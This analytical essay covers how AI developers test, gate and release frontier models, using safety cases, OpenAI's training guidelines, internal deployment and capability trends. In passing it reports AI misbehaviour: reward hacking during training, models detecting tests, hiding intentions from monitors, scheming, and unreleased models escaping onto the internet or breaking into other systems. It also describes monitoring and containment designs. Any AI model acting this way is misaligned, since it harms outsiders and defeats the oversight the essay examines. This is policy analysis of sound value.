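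Whether 10,000 failures would matter depends on how harmful each failure is. The developer can probably accept a model that is occasionally rude. But even one failure may be too many if it gives someone working instructions for a pathogen, and no realistic number of test runs will rule out a single failure.

The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use and don't influence one another. Attackers break this assumption because someone who finds a wording that works will reuse and share it. Models can also break it by recognizing a test and behaving better than usual.

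Adding a second safeguard can greatly reduce failures. If a separate monitor stops 99 of every 100 failures, only 100 out of 10,000 get through. But this holds only if the monitor's mistakes are independent of the model's, and a request unusual enough to make the model fail may well get past the monitor too.

### How a pass can hide a dangerous model

The worry with a capability test is that the model has the ability but the testers fail to bring it out. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that there is a 20 percent chance that its new model is over a threshold. The test has a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, meaning that it wrongly flags 5 percent of models that are below the threshold. How strong the evidence from a pass is then depends on what share of the models over the threshold the test catches. Among 1,000 models in the same position, 200 would be over the threshold and 800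 would be below.

| | Test catches 80% of models over the threshold | Test catches 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Over the threshold, flagged | 160 | 60 |
| Over the threshold, passed | 40 | 140 |
| Below the threshold, flagged | 40 | 40 |
| Below the threshold, passed | 760 | 760 |
| Chance that a model that passed is over the threshold | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% | 140 ÷ 900 ≈ 16% |

A pass on the better test lowers the estimated chance of danger from 20 percent to 5 percent, while a pass on the worse test lowers it only to 16 percent. The report may describe both results in exactly the same words.

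Elicitation can account for the whole difference between the columns. Two teams may use the same questions and pass mark, but one spends weeks on prompts, tools and further training, while the other asks each question once. A "below threshold" result therefore means little unless the testers report how hard they tried. METR found that frontier developers' policies generally call for evaluations that bring out a model's full capabilities. But nobody knows whether a given test catches 80 percent or 30 percent of the models over the threshold, because measuring that would require a supply of models already known to be over it.

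In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an early version of the framework, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) argued that no team, however good, can bring out every capability that people on the internet eventually will, and that developers should set thresholds with this in mind. If the dangerous level on a test is 60 points, and better tools found after release usually add 15, a model that scores 50 in the developer's hands could reach 65 within a year. The developer should therefore treat any score above 45 as a possible danger.

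That allowance is a safety margin, but it also causes the test to flag more harmless models. Suppose that lowering the pass mark in the table's better test raises the catch rate from 80 percent to 95, but also raises the false alarm rate from 5 percent to 25. Ten dangerous models now pass, along with 600 harmless ones, so a model that passes has a less than 2 percent chance of being dangerous. But the test also flags 200 harmless models, up from 40, and each of them will have to undergo more testing or carry protections it doesn't need.

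The starting estimate matters as much as the test. If the developer initially thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as not, a model that passes the better test in the table still has a 17 percent chance of being dangerous (100 missed models out of 575 passes). So a test that was good enough when models were far from a threshold will not be good enough when they get close to it, even if the test is as accurate as before.

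### Claim, argument, evidence

Developers need the structured argument of a safety case to explain why test scores should reassure anyone. British nuclear regulation formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and aviation, defense and other dangerous industries adopted them later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that the risk is not unacceptable.

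The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, sets one out for cyberattacks. It starts from a main claim and breaks it into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. A much simplified version might run as follows:

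- Claim: offering this model to the public does not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattack.
- Argument: the model could add serious risk only in certain ways, such as by helping a beginner break into a company's network or by helping experts find unknown flaws faster. Each of these involves tasks that have harmless equivalents, known as proxy tasks. If the model fails the proxy tasks under realistic conditions, it cannot help much with the real ones.
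- Evidence: the model's results on the proxy tasks, with a record of the tools, attempts and further training the testers used.

Writing the argument out shows where it could fail in ways that the scores would not reveal. The developer may have left out a route to harm, given the model worse tools than an attacker would, or chosen proxy tasks that are harder than the real ones, in which case the model's failure on them proves little.

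An inability argument also stops working once the model succeeds at the tasks. OpenAI reached that point with Astra when it could no longer rule out Critical cyber capability. The case then has to rest on safeguards or evidence that the model will not misuse its capabilities.

Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organization, agreed with OpenAI in November 2026 to assess claims of the latter sort. Mowshowitz lists them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not reward models for subverting their developer's intentions, that strong tests do not elicit such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The claims support one another. For example, a clean record from internal use is weak evidence unless the claim about detection also holds, because a model could otherwise subvert its developer without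 anyone noticing.

### What OpenAI would require before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards it for doing well. Models also learn to cheat at this stage if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behavior appears at each level of capability.

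The documentation covers three layers of protection. The first is meant to keep the model from learning bad behavior. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing (卜) for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would use AI agents to find and repair training tasks that a model could win by cheating, and people would also check the data. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often a model recognizes that it is in a test, and block the run if this reaches a set level. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions from the people who monitor it.

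Containment is the next layer. OpenAI would harden both the sealed environments in which models train and the computers that host them, then attack them repeatedly with versions of the model still in training. It would keep unalterable records of what agents do so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. The last layer is live monitoring, meant to catch nearly every known kind of misbehavior even if that means more false alarms. If nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically.

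Before the run can start or continue, someone else on the team looks for holes in the safety case, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can reportedly veto the run. This is stronger than the arrangement in OpenAI's 2025 framework, under which executives can act without the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. All of these people work for OpenAI, though, and a delay costs their own company money. The guidelines also require OpenAI to give auditors enough access to check the case, and to have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate it.

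OpenAI was still implementing these guidelines when it published them. They cover only reinforcement learning, not use of the finished model inside or outside the company. In November, OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training.

The guidelines are mostly a list of precautions, and a developer could take them all and still not know how likely a serious failure is. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the list good and far better than current practice, but doubts that following it all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on listing risks one by one, which can leave out the one that matters. He would also count an attempt at misbehavior as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up. That seems right, since a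 blocked attempt is evidence about the model as well as the safeguard.

### Objections from safety engineering

The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases begin too late. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers develop the case from the first design decisions until the system goes out of service. AI researchers have mostly written cases about whether a finished model is safe to release, and they tend to conclude that it is safe because testers could not find a problem. Passengers trust an aircraft because engineers made choices throughout its design that reduce the chance of a crash, and test flights are only one step among many.

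The objection applies to the inability argument, which would be the same however carelessly the developer had trained the model. OpenAI's guidelines partly address the objection by moving the safety case into training. But they still cover only one stage, and Feakins and colleagues object to dividing a safety case into separate stages because a decision early in training can affect everything after it.

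The comparison with aircraft is limited because nobody can calculate from a training plan what a model can do or will tend to do, as an engineer can calculate from a wing's design how much load it will bear. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on AI systems. A full record of careful decisions is worth having, but until developers understand much better how training produces behavior, assurance will have to rely more on tests than it does in aviation.

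They also find gaps in the reasoning of existing cases. In the cyber inability template, for example, evidence sits directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. There should be an argument between the two that explains why failing the proxy tasks means that the system is harmless.

The profession uses "paper safety" to describe a safety case that only confirms a decision someone has already made. The researcher Greenblatt has raised a similar worry about AI, arguing that writing safety cases harms developers' thinking, so they should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. OpenAI's written dissent seems designed to prevent paper safety, but a colleague on the same team may be less critical than someone outside it.

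Their remedy is ordinary risk management. The developer keeps a hazard log, which lists each possible source of harm and what anyone has done about it. The developer removes the hazards it can and reduces the others. A named person then has to accept the remaining risk, called the residual risk, or pay for further reductions. British regulation has a standard for this decision, "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner of a risk stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

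This standard is harder to apply to catastrophes. As Feakins and colleagues note, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe seems to make the severity infinite, and then no precaution could cost too much. They offer the standard as a way to avoid this conclusion, but someone still has to put a finite value on the harm before weighing costs against it. In their example of residual risk, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut the rate of scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. That is a large improvement, but it could still mean thousands of cases in a million uses, and a named owner who accepts the remaining risk needs some reason to think this is tolerable.

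### Who has to prove what

Whether a developer can proceed on weak evidence depends on who has the burden of proof. A permissive rule allows expansion unless someone shows that it is dangerous, while a strict rule requires evidence of safety first.

In the table above, a pass left either a 5 percent or a 16 percent chance that the model was over the threshold. The permissive rule lets both models go ahead, because nobody has shown that either is dangerous. Under the strict rule, the answer depends on how much risk counts as safe. Suppose that wrongly letting a dangerous model through does 50 times as much harm as wrongly holding back a harmless one (another invented number). Then it is better to hold back any model with more than a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2 percent, of being over the threshold. Both models would have to wait. A pass would be enough only on the test with the lower pass mark,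 which left a chance of about 1.6 percent.

The rules also give developers different incentives. If a model is held back only when tests show it is dangerous, a developer who tests less finds less and can proceed sooner. If a developer must show that a model is safe before proceeding, an untested model can't go ahead, so the developer has a reason to pay for better tests, but just as much reason to prefer a test the model will pass. A weak capability test therefore undermines the strict rule too, unless the developer must also show that the test would have caught a dangerous model.

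No test can prove that a model is harmless, so if the strict rule demanded complete proof, it would stop every model, including useful ones that would have hurt nobody. The rule is workable only if someone states how much risk is acceptable, and Stelling and colleagues found every company's framework weak on this point.

Existing policies mostly combine the two rules. Below a capability threshold, a developer can continue unless its tests show that the model has crossed it. Above the threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are sufficient, as OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires for High and Critical models. Crossing the threshold moves the burden of proof from whoever suspects danger to whoever wants to expand, and treating a model as though it has crossed, as a precaution, moves the burden sooner.

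In 2026 OpenAI began to accept the strict rule in more situations. In August it held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). It has also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors without human direction, "unless and until it can be done safely" (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*).

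Some critics think that OpenAI still puts the burden of proof in the wrong place when it trains models. One of them, Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that OpenAI treats its training runs as something that must happen and then tries to minimize the incidents. Heelan thinks that OpenAI should first have to guarantee that a run will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses, and that if this is hard to guarantee, that is the lab's problem. Mowshowitz is more willing to accept some damage, provided that it stays well within what OpenAI could pay for and that OpenAI does pay. He sees the risk of catastrophic or unlimited damage as very different. On this view, the burden should grow with the worst thing that could happen, so a small experiment in a sealed environment would need much less evidence than a run whose failure could spread across the internet.

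*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), from the Greek technology site InfoCom, reports that by December OpenAI was proposing that every company should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models are about to pass a set capability limit. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI had presented a plan for international safety standards in September and said it did not mean licensing, compulsory checks before release or official approval of models. On those terms, a developer could accept the burden of proof and still decide for itself whether it has met it.

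## At which points should permission be checked?

A developer that accepts the burden of proof also has to decide when to meet it. Many safety policies put the main test just before public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares this with crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, which make sense because the main risk is to the customer. But an AI model can harm people who never use it, sometimes while it is still in training. A developer could therefore check permission before pretraining, during reinforcement learning, before its own staff use the model, before release, and before it widens access or gives the model more autonomy. The developer knows more at each later point, but more harm may already have happened.

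### Before and during training

Before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, there is no model to test. The developer knows how much computing power it plans to use and how its earlier models turned out. It can forecast the new model's scores, but Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it could not predict its safety margins with confidence. A check at this point therefore mostly covers the company's preparations, such as whether the weights will be secure, whether monitoring is ready, and what the company will do if the model turns out stronger than forecast.

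The safest point to stop is before the model exists, because it cannot yet have hurt anyone. But a mistaken stop at this point also loses the most, because the developer gives up the whole model, including all the uses that nobody would have objected to.

During pretraining, the main danger is theft of the weights. Reinforcement learning adds other dangers because the model now runs code, uses tools and looks for ways to earn rewards. The September incident at OpenAI, in which a model in training reached the internet, happened at this stage. The developer also learns much more at this stage, since it can save copies of the model at intervals, test each one, and read the records of what the model did. Each result applies to a version that further training will soon replace, which is a reason to test often. Pausing is a fairly small setback because the developer loses time and the use of its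 chips but can resume from the last saved copy.

### Before employees use the model

Once training ends, the developer can run its full set of tests on the finished model. At that point the developer has not yet seen the model do real work, and its own staff are usually the first to use the model that way.

A model can cause serious harm before it is released. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that an employee could misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests, or an outsider could steal it. A model that writes research code could also tamper with experiments by altering numbers or steering researchers toward dead ends, which would affect later models. One unreleased OpenAI model, instructed to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code.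 Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Transformer that such cases resemble a new airplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

Companies often remove protections at this stage. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that their usual safeguards were off when their models broke into other companies' systems during tests. Capability tests have to get past refusals, but with the safeguards off, only the sealed environment protects outsiders. The developer therefore needs good evidence that this environment is secure before the test begins.

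A company that keeps a model from its staff loses any help the model would have given them. It also loses evidence, because real work exposes failures that tests miss, as OpenAI found with its model for long tasks. Giving a small group access first, with narrow permissions and full monitoring, provides most of that evidence at less risk.

Outsiders see little of these decisions. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) write that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate AI research, with limited external oversight. Anthropic's thirty-day deadline for publishing an analysis applies to models its staff are already using. OpenAI's newer review happens before employees get the model, which is the right time for it, but OpenAI still makes the decision.

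An outside assessor can also assess models on a schedule. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not a company is about to release anything. A model that a company never releases would still be assessed, as long as the company keeps taking part.

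### The gap between internal and public models

The best evidence on how far ahead internal models are comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and research spending, and about 15 staff interviews. METR measured progress on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised by a true speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

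Someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have missed this. The public record fits a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The internal models rule out that explanation, in his view, and raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Three of them, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* When METR published its report on November 5, Model 2 had been complete for at least three months but was still unreleased.

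The gap matters for Anthropic's rules. Its threshold for automated research depends on whether AI has plausibly doubled the speed of progress, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already. METR attributes most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused two-thirds of the extra speed, it would account for a factor of about 1.6, which is less than a doubling, so Cotra's conclusion depends on how strictly Anthropic interprets its threshold. Either way, much of the evidence comes from models that a check at release would not yet have covered.

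Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

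In *If it's not safe for the public*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Brinton used METR's chart to estimate the gap between the best internal and public models. He compared them day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found an average difference of about 5 AECI points, ranging from 4.5 to 5.4 depending on his assumptions. This is his own calculation, not a METR finding. His count begins when an early Mythos Preview reached most of Anthropic's staff, so it leaves out any earlier period when the gap was smaller. The average is therefore a rough estimate for those seven months, not a constant.

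A five-point gap is hard to interpret without a rate of progress. If the internal frontier rises by 30 points a year, an invented figure, the gap is two months of progress, and each further month of delay before release adds two and a half points to it, as long as work inside the company continues as usual.

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures newsletter, tentatively recommends that developers not delay a public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The main risk it describes is that an internal model will help build a more capable successor out of public view, and that this successor, or the few people who control it, could then seize power. Delaying only the release gives outsiders less time to notice this.

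### Should laboratories use only released models for research?

To close the gap, Brinton proposes a rule that laboratories may do their own research only with models they have released to the public. A company that wanted its best model to help build the next one would first have to make it fit for public release. He thinks the rule would let the public watch any rapid acceleration, cost the companies little revenue, and preserve the American lead over China. He does not claim that it would slow development enough by itself.

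Others have suggested sharing with a narrower group or restricting only the leader. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* proposes that any laboratory using a model internally must also serve it to researchers at other laboratories, so that no one gains a private advantage from self-improvement. Companies currently do the opposite. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its models in August 2025, when OpenAI staff were using Anthropic's coding tool shortly before the launch of GPT-5. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted by Willison (2026), argues that if a company has the best model and says the world should slow down, it should make sure it cannot use that model itself. Howard does not want a slowdown, but he objects that Anthropic, while leading, lets its own staff use its top model for frontier research and has said it will sabotage others who try.

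Brinton's rule is flawed because public use and internal research carry different dangers. A single test cannot settle whether a model is acceptable for both. A model that could teach a stranger to make a pathogen may pose little risk when only fifty vetted engineers can use it. Another model might behave well in a public chat window but be dangerous inside the company, where it can edit training code and run on far more computing power than any customer could buy.

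The rule also gives companies a reason to release too early. A laboratory that could not use its best model until the public had it would be under competitive pressure to lower its standard for release. Release would also help rivals, who could train their own models on the new model's answers.

The word "released" is also ambiguous. *Model access for third parties* ranks the ways outsiders can end up with less access than insiders. The worst is when a company never releases its best models, the next is when it releases them after a long lag, and the third is when its safeguards bind only outsiders. A laboratory could comply with Brinton's rule by releasing a version that refuses most advanced research while its own staff used the same model without those refusals. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover versions, permissions and computing power as well as the name of the model. Someone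 would also have to separate research from testing, because a developer must use a model to evaluate it, and safety researchers may need the strongest model for their own work.

These objections seem strong enough to defeat the rule as a test of safety. The rule still has some value as a limit on secrecy, and outsiders can observe a public release far more easily than a company's internal risk review. A separate check before a model works on its successor would address the danger better, perhaps with a waiting period before that work begins.

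### Release in stages

By the time a developer considers release, it has test results and has often used the model internally for months. Release adds many more users, some of them hostile. The developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't take back published weights or anything people have already learned from the model. Delay also harms people when the model could help them defend themselves, for instance by finding security flaws before attackers do.

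Staged access provides some of the benefit while the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic staged access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's system card describes "powerful cybersecurity skills" that serve attack as well as defense, according to Global News' *Anthropic says new Claude Mythos AI is too risky for public use* (2026). In tests, the model found thousands of flaws in operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave it to about 50 organizations that manage critical infrastructure and limited its use to cybersecurity. Westword's *White House Wants to Vet Powerful AI Models for Risks* reports that the White House objected when Anthropic wanted to add more organizations. The company's own process was therefore not the only check on wider access.

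Anthropic later made Claude Fable, a model of the Mythos class, generally available. Fable was rolled back for a period, which Brinton's calculation has to allow for, so even general release was reversible. The 50 partners, unlike an anonymous attacker, had signed terms and had something to lose, so a clean record from them was not enough to justify release to the public. Their experience could show how useful the model was and how it failed in honest work, but evidence that it would resist abuse had to come from attacks on its safeguards.

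The restriction also applied only to outsiders. Most of Anthropic's staff could use an early version from late February, so the dangers of internal use began about six weeks before the announcement.

OpenAI restricted access in similar ways that April. GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, went only to "qualified customers" in a trusted-access program, and GPT-5.4-Cyber was also closed to the public, according to Vesti.bg's *Твърде опасен за хората?*, a Bulgarian report based on a *TIME* article. With GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI instead gave users different levels of access to the abilities of a single model. Its launch announcement said selected organizations would get the model first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. The public version refuses advanced cyberattack requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities.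 OpenAI plans to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a program called Daybreak.

OpenAI's method gives the public the rest of the model's abilities much sooner, but its safeguards must work against every user, because anyone who finds a jailbreak effectively gains a higher tier's access. With Mythos Preview, a stranger would first have had to get into an approved organization's account or steal the weights. Ability tiers therefore need stronger evidence that safeguards work, and a developer should have that evidence before launch rather than gather it from public use.

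### Authority that can grow and shrink

A system can also outgrow its evidence after release, or conditions around it can change. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes to recalculate what an agent may do whenever something relevant to its authority changes. The person or organization in charge sets a ceiling. Below it, the agent's current authority depends on evidence, and a piece of evidence *e* counts at time *t* only if

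Valid(*e*, *t*) and Applicable(*e*, *X*ₜ),

where *X*ₜ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings. The evidence that counts supports claims about the agent, and a policy turns those claims into permissions and limits.

The two conditions distinguish flawed evidence from evidence about different circumstances. Suppose testers approve a trading agent under normal market conditions and the market then crashes. The test results are still valid for normal conditions, but they don't apply to the crash. The system might cut the size of the agent's trades, require a person to approve each one, or let the agent only make recommendations. New evidence could later restore the agent's authority, up to the ceiling.

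Actions that have been approved but not yet carried out need a separate check. The system assigns a new number each time the agent's authority changes, and every approval carries the number current when it was given. If the agent's limit is lowered while an order approved under number 41 waits in a queue, the number advances to 42. The market gateway then rejects the order because its number is out of date, and the agent has to request approval again.

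Shajari built this for one domain and tested it in controlled scenarios with a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored authority as the evidence changed, and it blocked outdated orders at the gateway. This shows that the mechanism can work as programmed. The paper specifies a general framework for other domains but does not test it in them, and it does not claim to show that the method prevents harm across domains. The design also depends on people recording which conditions each piece of evidence relies on. If nobody records that a test assumed a calm market, the software may not reduce authority when the market crashes.

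Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, apply a similar idea to robots, which earn autonomy under supervision. Each permission covers one robot, one type of task and one site, so a robot that may work alone in a warehouse still needs separate permission to do so in a care home. The levels run from A0 (remote control by a person) to A5 (unrestricted autonomy). No robot can currently earn A5, because Eide and Holt think the evidence could not support it. Robots that learn on the job have lower maximum levels, since they may no longer behave as they did when assessed.

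In the paper's example, a robot in a care institution needs at least 400 supervised hours to earn conditional autonomy, level A3. Its behavior must have required staff to intervene no more than 0.25 times per 100 hours. It must also follow its fallback steps, such as moving to a safe position and calling someone, at least 98 percent of the time, and have no unresolved injury or near miss. A robot that later fails to maintain this record automatically drops a level, and an injury that needs treatment cancels the permission.

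None of this has been tested experimentally yet, and Eide and Holt call the numbers proposals, not validated values. Their company, Wybe Labs, designed two of the scheme's three layers. Their main empirical support is earlier work by Google DeepMind, in which every leading model tested broke the physical safety limits set for a particular robot at least 30 percent of the time. That is a good reason for further checks, but it does not show that 400 hours is enough.

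A short calculation suggests that 400 hours is too short to test whether a robot meets a limit of 0.25 interventions per 100 hours. The limit allows one intervention in that time. Suppose that the robot's true rate is 1 per 100 hours, four times the limit, and that interventions occur independently. It would average four in 400 hours, but about one time in eleven it would have one or none and pass. Even 400 hours without an intervention would only rule out rates above 0.75 per 100 hours with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. To show with the same confidence that its rate is within the limit, the robot would need 1,200 hours without an intervention. Automatic demotion partly compensates, because a robot that passed by luck should soon need more help than its level allows, but by then it will have been working with less supervision.

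## How can capability and assurance be tracked side by side?

A care robot stays roughly the same machine while it works through its 1,200 hours, but AI developers often have a stronger model before they finish gathering evidence about the last one. They therefore need to know both how fast capability is growing and how much of it their evidence covers. Researchers regularly publish several measures of capability, but there is no established series for assurance.

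### Task length

The best-known measure of AI capability over time is METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR uses more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and has timed professionals on most of them. Each model attempts every task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the length of the task, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

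A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and models usually finish them much faster. The model has about an even chance of success across tasks of that length, but its chance varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from skilled people who are new to the project, and someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

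Estimates of how fast the horizon grows depend on the start date. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. METR had just enlarged its task suite, and the old suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months.

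The figures for individual models are much less certain than the trend. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. At one doubling every four months, that interval spans about 15 months of progress. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little basis for setting an upper limit. METR treats any value above 16 hours on that suite as unreliable. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the others.

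Critics doubt that the series is informative about real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is small and biased and that the tasks are contrived. METR acknowledges that all of its tasks can be scored automatically, that none involves interacting with other agents, and that few penalize mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the forecasts with records of real work at OpenAI and Google. He finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, at an 80 percent success rate, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

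Growth looks faster at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 23 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46 percent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with METR's faster doubling times but doesn't confirm them.

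For a checkpoint, the criticism matters more for some dangers than for others. Models' judgment still seems weak. In METR's November update, models designed new evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. This is somewhat reassuring about fully automated research, but less so about cyberattacks, because an attacker can usually tell at once whether an attack has worked, much as a computer can score one of METR's tasks.

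### One score from many benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, publishes a broader measure called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines each model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch uses the models tested on several to estimate how hard each benchmark is. Similarly, a teacher could compare two students who sat different exams by looking at the results of classmates who sat both.

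The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the distance between two models' scores is meaningful, according to Globaia, a site that charts the index. Epoch also refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so old scores can shift by a few points.

Since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, the top score has risen by 14 points a year. Models without step-by-step reasoning have gained 6 points a year. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI dates the change of pace to April 2024, when the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15, and finds that METR's series sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. The speed-up is therefore probably not specific to one test, although both series rely heavily on programming and mathematics.

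The index can be more precise than the time horizon. Epoch's 90 percent interval for OpenAI's o3 covers about three points, or less than three months of progress. But a score of 147 does not show what harm a model could do. A model could gain five points from mathematics alone without getting better at virology. The index is therefore a reasonable trigger for a review but a poor capability threshold. The same is true of log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, which developers can measure during training.

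### Separate trends for separate dangers

The UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, uses a different measure for each danger. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems and covers models released up to October 2025. The length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete in half of their attempts rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. The institute estimates that this length doubled about every eight months. It calls that doubling time an upper bound, so the true pace may have been faster.

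In biology, the institute compares models with people with doctorates. Models first beat these experts on open-ended questions in 2024, and by 2025 they scored up to 60 percent higher. For self-replication, the institute measures the success rate on simplified tasks such as buying computing power, and the best result rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025. Nobody has worked out the conversion needed to put these trends on one chart.

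A model's skills can also be uneven within a single domain. In the same biology tests, models were better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory work but still poor at designing a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) from start to finish. And a trend can rise because testers try harder. When the institute spent two weeks improving the tools and prompts around one model, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with no change to the model itself.

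### What an assurance series could count

The most basic measure is evaluation coverage, the share of relevant dangers and capability levels for which a test still gives an informative result. If a developer lists five dangers and has informative tests for three, its coverage is at best 60 percent.

For each test, the developer can record how many doublings of the model's time horizon remain before the test saturates. If a model has an eight-hour horizon and the suite has reliable tasks of up to 32 hours, two doublings remain, which is eight months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. The age of a result is also more informative in doublings than in months. At the same rate, a five-month-old result describes a frontier whose horizon is now about 2.4 times as long.

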